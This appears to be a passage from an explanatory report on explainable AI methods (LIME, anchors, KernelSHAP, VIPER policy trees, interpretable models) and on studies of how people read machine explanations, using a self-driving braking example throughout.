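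Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, takes no extra work and makes LIME produce the same list every time. This helps an investigator reconstruct what a supervisor saw. It also makes comparisons cleaner, which is why Patel used the same seeds before and after changing the age data. But the list is no more accurate, and fixing the seed hides the fact that another seed would have produced a different one. DLIME, a variant that picks similar real records instead of random perturbations, also gives repeatable results, but Tan and colleagues caution that its surrogates may not fit the model well locally.

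Repeating the explanation shows how uncertain it is. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times per decision and compared the spread of the factors' weights. Their score for two factors is 0 when the spreads coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. If both spreads are bell curves of the same width, the score is

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2s

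where Δ is the gap between the average weights, s is the standard deviation from run to run, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose two factors average 0.30 and 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then z is 1 and the score is 0.81, so the order is fairly safe. If the second factor averaged 0.29, the score would be 0.33, and the order would mean little.

Generating 50 explanations of a random forest one after another, at half a second each, would take 25 seconds, and 50 image explanations would take nearly four minutes. Refitting the surrogate to random subsets of one run's perturbations would be much quicker, because the model wouldn't have to process any new inputs. With either method, printing an interval next to each weight would give the reader three numbers per factor instead of one.

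Conti and colleagues' approach can also shorten the explanation. They look for the largest number of top factors whose scores all exceed a chosen threshold, and call the order of those factors reliable. A display could show only these factors. In their experiments, scores were generally lower further down the list, so the omitted factors would mostly be the least important. A developer could do the repeated runs before release to find how many factors are usually reliable for each kind of decision, so the operator wouldn't have to wait.

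Averaging ten runs reduces the noise about as much as one run with ten times the perturbations, and takes about as long. Averaging doesn't fix a bad kernel, since the average of ten lists of near-zero weights is also near zero. If each run picks its own five factors, the average can contain more than five, and someone has to shorten the list again. Averaging across different methods is harder to justify, because LIME's weights and SHAP's shares measure different things and their mean has no clear meaning.

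Developers can also make the methods agree by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, with a setting for how much agreement to require. This doesn't delay operators or give them more to read when a decision is due, but developers can only do it if they control the training. Two methods can still agree on the wrong factor, so developers would have to check the explanations against the model.

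## Which other simple models can stand in, and should one make the decision itself?

Even a stable LIME list may have the wrong form to describe the model. In the braking example, a rule or a small tree can show the joint effect of the object and the wet road, which LIME's list cannot. If a small tree matches the model closely enough, it could make the decision itself, and there would be no separate explanation that could be wrong.

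### Rules that fix the answer

An *anchor* is a rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever else changes in the input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed it as an alternative to LIME, the same researchers' earlier method. In one example, a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME assigns "not" a positive weight, and a reader who expects the word to have the same effect in "not good" will be wrong. The anchor is the rule "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive", which clearly doesn't cover "not good".

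Each rule A comes with two numbers:

precision(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from the altered copies that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the share of all altered copies that satisfy A

Ribeiro and colleagues require a rule to have a precision of at least 0.95. Because the software can only estimate precision from a sample, it keeps sampling until there is enough statistical confidence that a rule meets this threshold. Among the rules that pass, it selects the one with the widest coverage.

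Suppose the car brakes whenever the model's score exceeds 0.5. Half the altered copies contain an object and, independently, half show a wet road. The car brakes only when both are present.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 25% | 100% |
| object in lane | 50% | 50% |
| wet road | 50% | 50% |
| object in lane and wet road | 100% | 25% |

Only the last rule is an anchor. It shows the joint effect of the two conditions, which LIME's list could not include, but it doesn't give the score or show which condition mattered more.

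Forty components allow far too many rules to check them all, so the software builds each rule one condition at a time. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step and uses most of its queries on those it can't yet tell apart. In 2018, each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

The precision is measured on altered copies, not on real cases. For photographs, the researchers kept the patches named in the rule and pasted another picture over the rest. This produced dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies, which the network still called beagles. A braking rule with 95% precision on such pictures might be more or less precise on real roads.

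Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's answers to new inputs and could say "I don't know". Two tasks used tables (incomes and re-arrests), and two used questions about a picture. These are the results after the students had seen a single explanation:

| Task | LIME: answered | LIME: correct when answering | LIME: seconds | Anchor: answered | Anchor: correct when answering | Anchor: seconds |
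|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 89% | 68% | 28.5 | 43% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Re-arrests | 55% | 98% | 24.6 | 25% | 98% | 14.4 |
| Picture 1 | 72% | 58% | 8.6 | 32% | 93% | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | 54% | 76% | 11.1 | 27% | 99% | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster and hardly ever wrong, but they answered less than half the time. Multiplying the columns shows that, on incomes, students with LIME were right about 61% of the time and wrong about 28%, while students with anchors were right 43% of the time and never wrong. Students with LIME gave more correct answers on all four tasks, but also many more wrong ones on three. An anchor is therefore the better choice when a wrong guess does much more harm than giving no answer.

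The groups were small and the results varied. After a second explanation, accuracy on re-arrests fell to 73% with LIME and stayed at 96% with anchors, but on incomes LIME was slightly ahead, with 90% against 87% for anchors.

Anchors work worst when the model is nearly undecided. For one person to whom the model gave a 0.57 probability of a high income, the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using LIME in such cases, but in Burger's experiments linear surrogates were also least accurate when the model was nearly undecided. A rule with nine conditions does make it clear that the decision was close.

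### Contributions that add up

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, but weights the altered copies differently. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose the weights so that the factors' contributions add up exactly to the model's output. These contributions are *Shapley values*. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their share of the team's winnings, calculated by averaging what they add over every order in which the players could join.

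Two components can be added in two orders. Adding the object first raises the braking score from 0.1 to 0.4, while adding it after the wet road raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. The object's 0.5, given earlier, is the average of these two increases, and the wet road's 0.3 is calculated the same way.

Ten components can join in more than three million orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted least-squares fit gives the same values if a copy with s of its M components present has the weight

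π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s components out of M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the model on the complete input and on the empty one. With ten components, a copy that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, but so does a copy that keeps only one. Both count 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. LIME's weights fall with every component removed, so KernelSHAP isn't local in the same sense.

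In return, Shapley values have a guarantee that LIME's weights lack. They are the only additive scores that match the model's output, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every combination of the other features.

The formula can still be inaccurate between the two ends. For an object on a dry road, it gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, where the model gives 0.4, so a supervisor using it would expect the car to brake when it wouldn't. LIME's formula gave 0.489, which is also too high but correctly below the braking threshold.

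Lundberg and Lee also asked crowd workers to divide the credit for a made-up sickness score. The score was 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one, and 0 for a patient with neither. The workers' answers were much closer to the Shapley values, 1 point for each symptom, than to LIME's weights. But a division of credit that people find natural can still mislead them about the model. Someone who reads "fever 1, cough 1" will probably expect the score to fall if the cough goes away, when it would actually rise from 2 to 5.

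KernelSHAP also has the same problem as LIME with impossible inputs. To switch a feature off, it should average the model's output over the values that feature takes in otherwise similar cases. To reduce computation, it usually treats the features as independent instead, so it can combine values that never occur together.

### Which passages drove a language model's answer?

The sparse linear approach can be applied to large language models if the components are sentences or whole documents instead of words. Suppose a model answers a question from twenty documents in its prompt. *TracLLM* (2025) describes LIME as treating each document as a component, removing some of them, and fitting its formula to the probability of the original answer given the documents that remain. ContextCite, a version of this procedure, gives all the altered prompts equal weight. *TracLLM* found that the approach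 does not work well on long prompts.

A model can also answer from what it learned in training. Removing every document would then hardly change the probability of the answer, so the formula would have a high intercept and small weights. Showing only the top three documents would suggest that the answer depends on them, so the display should also include the intercept.

Many companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. For these cases, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) gives the finished answer to a smaller open model, which computes how probable that answer is with parts of the prompt missing. This avoids repeated calls to the expensive model. However, the weights describe how the small model connects the prompt to the answer, and the large one may have connected them differently. Someone would first have to check on a sample how well the two models match, as Liu and colleagues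 did with their cheaper model.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't query the language model at the time of explanation. One network learns from the model's prompts and answers to score how well a prompt and an answer fit together. A second network learns from those scores to pick out the prompt sentences behind any chosen sentence of the answer. It does this in a single pass, but the reader depends on two approximations instead of one.

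Rezaee and colleagues also ran a sentence-level LIME on short biographies that a language model had written from a list of facts. In 76% of cases, LIME's top fact was among the top-rated facts of a method that removes one sentence at a time. For a method that traces the model's attention through its layers, the figure was 17%. So the methods disagree about prompts, as they do about tables and news articles.

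Rezaee and colleagues test the selected sentences directly. They give the model only those sentences and check whether it still gives the same answer, then remove them from the full text and check whether the answer changes. This takes two more queries per answer, compared with the hundreds that LIME may need.

### A tree around one decision

LIME's surrogate can also be a decision tree, which can capture joint effects. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a *neural decision tree*, which replaces the abrupt split at each threshold with a smooth curve. An ordinary tree may send a car doing 54.9 mph down the left branch and one doing 55.1 mph down the right, but a neural decision tree sends a car near the threshold partly down both. The method first grows an ordinary tree on the perturbations, then adjusts all its thresholds and outputs together to reduce the weighted squared error.

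The tests used eight tabular data sets and, as the black box, a neural network with four hidden layers. Fidelity is R² on perturbations around each input. Stability is the average similarity between the lists of feature importances from repeated runs, with a maximum of 1.

| Data set | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: ordinary tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
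|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
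| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, averaging 0.75 against 0.51 for the linear surrogate. The exception was Ames housing, where the linear surrogate's fidelity was much higher. The ordinary tree also had lower fidelity than the linear surrogate on the diabetes data. A tree has to approximate a steady slope in steps, so it isn't always the better choice.

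The neural tree was less stable everywhere, and clearly so on the digits data. The paper argues that this variation may raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That might be true for a researcher who compares many runs, but an operator sees only one.

It is also harder to read than an ordinary tree, because its soft splits send each input down every branch to some degree and its output blends all the leaves. Someone who traces only the main path sees an approximation of the surrogate, which itself approximates the model.

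### Trees that copy a controller

If a braking model runs ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and a surrogate that matches 99% of them differs on the other 360. Those differences might all be harmless, or one might occur when a child steps into the road.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. In *reinforcement learning*, a network learns its policy by trial and error from a reward. Explaining a policy is harder than explaining a single classification, partly because each action affects what happens next. A stand-in that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the lorry than the network ever was, so it has no example to copy there. The reason for an action may also lie several steps ahead, as when a driver slows down to turn later. *ORCAID* (2026) notes that stand-ins for policies link single states to single actions and leave out this long-term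 behaviour.

The best-known method for turning a neural network's policy into a decision tree is VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). To handle unfamiliar situations, VIPER lets the tree take control and records every state it reaches, along with the action the network would have taken there. It adds these examples to the training data and grows a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

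VIPER also gives some states more weight than others. Let V(s) be the total reward the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. VIPER draws states for training in proportion to

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is what the worst possible action would cost. On an empty road, nearly any action will do and the difference is small. In front of an obstacle it is large, so the tree learns mostly from the states where a mistake matters.

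Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show why plain agreement is a bad target. A large prize lies just below a square near the left end, and a prize less than one point smaller lies at the right end. The best policy walks left and steps down at that square. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy only there, so its disagreement score is 1 in 300 with a time limit of 300 steps, but it walks past the prize and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

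With real policies too, how often a stand-in agrees with the original can be a poor guide to how well it plays. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a formula that agreed with a Pac-Man policy 82.9% of the time played badly, while a tree that agreed with a policy for another game only 54.7% of the time played better than the original.

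VIPER's trees played perfectly on three simple tasks, but their sizes varied widely. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes (questions and outcomes together). In the video game Pong, a tree with 31 nodes drew against the opponent and one with 127 won by 20 points, but a perfect 21 took 769. Making a simulated animal run took 9,757 nodes, and the tree still scored about 4% lower than the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same compromise, in which deeper trees come closer to the original's performance but are harder to read.

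A 769-node tree is too large to read during a game, but software can check every node. Bastani and colleagues used a program to try to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified version of Pong. The program instead found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree and ran the program again, and it completed the proof in under five seconds.

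The original network didn't have that flaw, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others. Checking a copy therefore proves nothing about the original. An engineer has to put the tree in control to benefit from the proof.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws the same conclusion about decisions in courts, hospitals and banks. Rudin first argues that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful to a black box, because it would then equal the model and people could use it instead of the black box.

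This argument is convincing for explanations of a whole model. The two-question tree reproduces all four scores of the braking example, so there is no reason to keep the original model. The argument is less convincing for local explanations. The anchor "object in lane and wet road" is right wherever it applies, but it can't replace the model because it doesn't cover any other situation.

The next premise is that an imperfect explanation is sometimes wrong. Rudin argues that if explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are incorrect, and because nobody knows which tenth, nobody can trust either the explanations or the model. That conclusion is too strong, because people sensibly rely on medical tests that are wrong more often than that, provided they know the error rate. Software can also catch some of the errors by comparing the surrogate's output with the model's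 in each case.

It can't catch an explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason, and Rudin's case is stronger here. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't. Rudin prefers to call such formulas "summaries of predictions".

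The argument also holds only if there is a readable model that is about as accurate. Rudin maintains that there usually is one for tables with meaningful columns. For example, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

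CORELS looks for the list of rules f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

A short model also gives people fewer entries to get wrong. If they get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. And a judge who can see a model's rules knows what they leave out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

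Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that few could meet it. Rudin's milder proposal is to require companies selling a black box to report how accurate a readable model would be. This would be worth doing even if the rest of the argument failed, because buyers could then see how much accuracy the black box is supposed to add.

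### Replies, and what readable models lose

The most serious reply is that some tasks may have no readable model. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that almost no rule-based system suits text or images, because the number of possible features is so large. Rudin answers that designers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But the experience Rudin cites comes from health care, criminal justice, power grids and finance, where much of the data fits in a table, unlike camera images or language model prompts.

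A partial explanation can also expose a fault. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to look for the word "portable" on the image, which identified the equipment rather than the illness. Rudin concedes that even an explanation of the black box would have revealed this. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time is good enough for this purpose, because a developer looking at fifty images will see the same word repeatedly. An operator looking at one decision can't see such a pattern, so Rudin's objection is stronger in that case.

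How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Rudin disputes the usual trade-off between readability and accuracy, which Mumuni and Mumuni describe, and objects that an early chart of it wasn't based on any data. On a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, however, the network predicted real costs better than a linear model fitted directly to the data. But linear models are only the simplest readable kind. A *generalised additive model*, which draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, can follow bends that a straight line misses and might close some of the gap.

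The newest figures come from *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which copied game-playing policies into three kinds of readable model and had the copies play. Here, logistic regression computes a separate weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. DQN, PPO and A2C are methods of training the original network. The table gives each copy's score as a percentage of the original's.

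| Game and original policy | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

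In six of the seven rows, at least one readable copy kept about 99% or more of the score. Linear regression failed because it produces a single number and rounds it to the nearest action's number, which treats action 7 as a stronger version of action 6. In the DQN row for Lunar Lander, higher agreement with the network again did not mean a higher score. The tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression scored more than four times as much.

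These results are less favourable to readable models than they look. Picking the best copy afterwards inflates the total, and the best one changes from row to row. In the first two games, a neural network turns the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, and the tree branches on tests such as whether number 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow that tree without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Only Lunar Lander uses quantities with a plain meaning, such as speed and angle, and there the best copies kept 198%, 99% and 55%.

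A readable braking system would have the same problem. A tree could make the decision from a few named facts ("object in lane", "distance 40 metres", "road wet"), and its explanation would always be faithful. But a network would still have to extract those facts from the camera image. If the network mistook the shadow of a bridge for an object, the tree's explanation would correctly show that it braked for an object in the lane, but not why the network detected one. To find the shadow, the supervisor would still need a surrogate for the network or a look at the camera image.

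## How much of an explanation do people take in?

People often take in only a small part of an explanation, and they spend the least time on it when they already agree with the machine. Researchers who want short explanations usually cite older psychology research. Koriche and colleagues, for example, justify their cap on the number of factors by saying that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and can work with only four or five interacting variables. Both figures come from experiments, but none of them involved reading a list of weighted factors.

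### Seven items and four variables

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment that both gave numbers near seven. In the first kind, people identified one stimulus at a time. Listeners asked to identify tones by number rarely confused four tones but often confused five or more. People could reliably tell apart about 6.5 levels on average across pitch, loudness, saltiness and similar qualities. In the second kind, people heard a list at one item per second and could repeat back about nine zeros and ones, or about five short words. Miller called it a "fundamental mistake" to treat these as one limit, and attributed the shared number to coincidence.

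Only the memory experiments resemble reading an explanation, and only loosely. An explanation's list stays on the screen, so an operator can look at it again instead of recalling it. Readers also differ in what they remember as one item. People remember familiar groups, which Miller called *chunks*, as single items. One psychologist who practised grouping zeros and ones could repeat back about 40 of them. "Dark band across the lane" is five words, but an experienced supervisor may well remember it as one chunk.

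*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argues that the important limit is on how many variables a person can consider together. For example, a choice of restaurant might depend on money, hunger and the importance of the occasion, with each changing the effect of the others. Counting the choice itself, that makes four variables, which the paper puts at roughly the limit for adults. People can get around this limit by splitting a task into steps or by combining variables, though they then lose sight of how the combined variables relate.

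Halford and other psychologists later tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Participants interpreted graphs of variables that altered one another's effects. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so the general public would probably not do better. The exact limit depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. If it does, as it did in 1998, a four-way interaction links five variables.

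LIME's list largely avoids this limit because its weights are added together. A supervisor can read 0.60 for the dark band and then 0.10 for the low sun without thinking about the two together. Ten such factors take longer to read than three, but no single step is harder. The anchor "object in lane and wet road" is also easy to check, one condition at a time. The limit matters when the supervisor wants to know how the object's effect depends on the road, the light and the speed all at once. LIME's list is easy to read partly because it leaves out such interactions. Halford and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to show few interactions, but they don't support any particular number of factors.

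### Longer rules and new terms

Two later studies measured how long people take to use explanations of different sizes. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and analysed results from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat, or which medicine suits it, and checked whether a recommendation followed from them. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a machine would produce.

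Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a similar study and analysed data from 367 of them. The researchers added two tasks. In one, people used the rules to work out a recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right recommendation wrong, or a wrong one right. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

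| Change to the explanation | 2018 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

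Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance, including both figures for repetition in 2019. The time each extra line added fell by about two thirds between the studies, so a designer can't treat these numbers as constants. The participants had to work through the "ands" and "ors" in each line, which is slower than reading one weighted factor. Even so, an extra line in the 2018 study took longer than the average of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' drivers needed to take over a car.

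People were faster when a rule spelled out its conditions than when it used a concept defined earlier in the explanation, even though spelling them out made the line longer. For example, a rule might say "wet road or ice" instead of "poor grip". This surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected the definitions to help. They suggest that the extra definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. A developer who shortens LIME's list by grouping factors under invented headings could therefore slow readers down, at least until they know the headings well.

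The extra complexity slowed people down but rarely made them less accurate. In the 2018 study, people made slightly more errors with longer explanations and slightly fewer with additional concepts, but both effects were clear only in the medicine version. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more carefully. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the explanation had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

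The type of question mattered much more. When Lage and colleagues varied the length of the explanation, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for what-if questions than for questions about what the system would recommend, and what-if questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A supervisor who wonders whether the car would have braked without the shadow is asking a what-if question, so even a short explanation may leave them with the hardest part of the job.

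In both studies, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who did badly during practice. Participants could take longer over a harder explanation, which an operator with a deadline can't do.

Readers sometimes prefer a longer explanation to the shortest one. For *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions. Participants rated explanations with two or three factors understandable more than 80% of the time, compared with under 75% for those with a single factor. They found one factor detailed enough about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three.

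Plain explanations with factors chosen by LIME scored higher for understandability with each added factor, up to three, the most that Liedeker and colleagues tried. They call two factors a "sweet spot" because two scored slightly better than three overall, but that comparison pools three types of explanation, including complicated ones of the form "even if X were different". They also collected only opinions, and Hase and Bansal found that higher ratings of explanations were not associated with better predictions of the model's output.

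### Six seconds per decision

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, and assumed that participants would read them. Each participant saw data on 15 Portuguese university students, such as grades and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. After each first answer, the participant saw the machine's prediction and gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw how much each factor mattered, as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

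Across the 283 people in the analysis, the median final decision took 5.9 seconds. The mean was 13.2 seconds, because a few people took several minutes. Final decisions took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the formats, since text takes longer to read and the highlighting was in a table that people had already studied.

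Some of the extra time may be due to differences between the study's rounds rather than between the formats. The groups with highlighting or no explanation were in the first round, in which the researchers had fixed the machine's answers in advance. The groups with bar charts and text were in the second round, which used a real model.

People spent only about half as long on the final decision when the machine's answer matched their first one. They abandoned a matching answer in only 0.68% of cases, so they almost never used the explanation to discover a shared mistake. If a supervisor and a braking model both mistake a shadow for an obstacle, the supervisor may barely glance at the explanation that would reveal the error.

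In the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. That figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general. The case was the easiest of the 15, and everyone who saw the instruction had already chosen the right answer, and the machine agreed with them. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. Some readers may also have noticed it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

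Accuracy did not rise with reading time. People were right in 75.1% of final decisions that took under two seconds, 73.3% of those that took two to five, 72.7% of those that took five to twenty, and 66.8% of those that took longer. People probably took longer over difficult cases, so these figures don't show that reading did harm. Overall, seeing the machine's prediction raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the machine alone was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%.

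People did change their answers more often with the longer formats. When the machine's answer differed from their first one, people switched to the machine's answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting had no clear effect.

Text persuaded some readers almost as often when the machine was wrong as when it was right. People without experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience were more discerning, switching 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, though, experienced people switched more often when the machine was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

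The whole analysis was exploratory. Spillner and colleagues chose it after finding that people hadn't read the explanations as expected, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The short reading times are harder to dispute.

### Explanations in fluent prose

A language model can explain a prediction in ordinary sentences, which might seem easier to take in than a list of weights. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such explanations with 320 people. Each participant made predictions for 20 cases, either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only once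 it was complete.

None of the three styles made a meaningful difference to accuracy, even though people learned the right answer after every case. Explanations had looked most promising with such feedback in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis. People followed the machine more often with neutral prose than with the prediction alone, but much of the increase came from cases in which the machine was wrong.

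Extremely persuasive prose also slowed people down. Marusich and colleagues started timing only when the full text was on the screen, so the delay doesn't include the time the text took to appear. They don't establish what people did with the extra seconds. Some may have reread the text, and others may have weighed an exaggerated argument against the data.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. The first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, described earlier, asked people to choose the missing panel of a visual pattern. The explanations didn't improve accuracy, but they raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The machine's answer alone had raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence almost unchanged.

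The second experiment compared prose with numbers. Each participant solved ten puzzles, and the machine's answer was wrong on four of them. The 20 people who saw prose explanations corrected 16.2% of the machine's errors (13 of 80). Another 20, who saw the machine's probability for every possible answer, corrected 37.5% (30 of 80). A probability for every answer offers more help than a single confidence figure, because it also shows which other answers the machine rated as likely.

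This evidence for numbers over prose is weak. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those among the four kinds of AI support about 5.5% of the time (p = .055), just above the usual 5% cutoff. Also, the answers with prose came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those with probabilities came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. The two models may have made different kinds of mistakes, some easier to spot than others. Overall accuracy was similar across the four kinds of support, at 53.5% to 60.5%.

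The probabilities may be more useful to software than to people. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the machine's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. Participants who saw the probabilities were 60.5% accurate. The calculation was done afterwards on the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs testing with new people.

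The third experiment reversed the result. Eighty people answered questions from a law school admission test, and this time OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the predictions, the prose and the probabilities. The predictions were again wrong on four questions out of ten.

| What people saw with the prediction | Machine's errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each answer | 35.0% | 47.0% |
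| Explanation written by an expert | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the language model | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the differences were far too large to be due to chance, and only the group given the language model's prose scored above the machine's own 60%. The probabilities were less informative than in the puzzles because GPT-5 was often very confident in wrong answers. The researchers also suggest that prose suits these questions because both the questions and the explanations are verbal arguments, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes.

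The law-test readers could compare the explanation with the question and look for a bad step. A supervisor watching a road has to compare words with a camera image. That task is closer to the visual puzzles, where prose did not improve accuracy.

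## What changes when the operator is short of time?

Under time pressure, people tend to follow the machine more, including when it is wrong. Their own decisions also get worse, so the machine's advice can be more useful to them when they check it least. A display that shows how the machine reached its advice often helps, but mostly by getting people to accept good advice. It does little to help them reject bad advice, as a supervisor must when a car brakes for a shadow. The main experiments with deadlines used explanations other than LIME's, so they are only indirect evidence about stand-in models.

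### Logic puzzles against the clock

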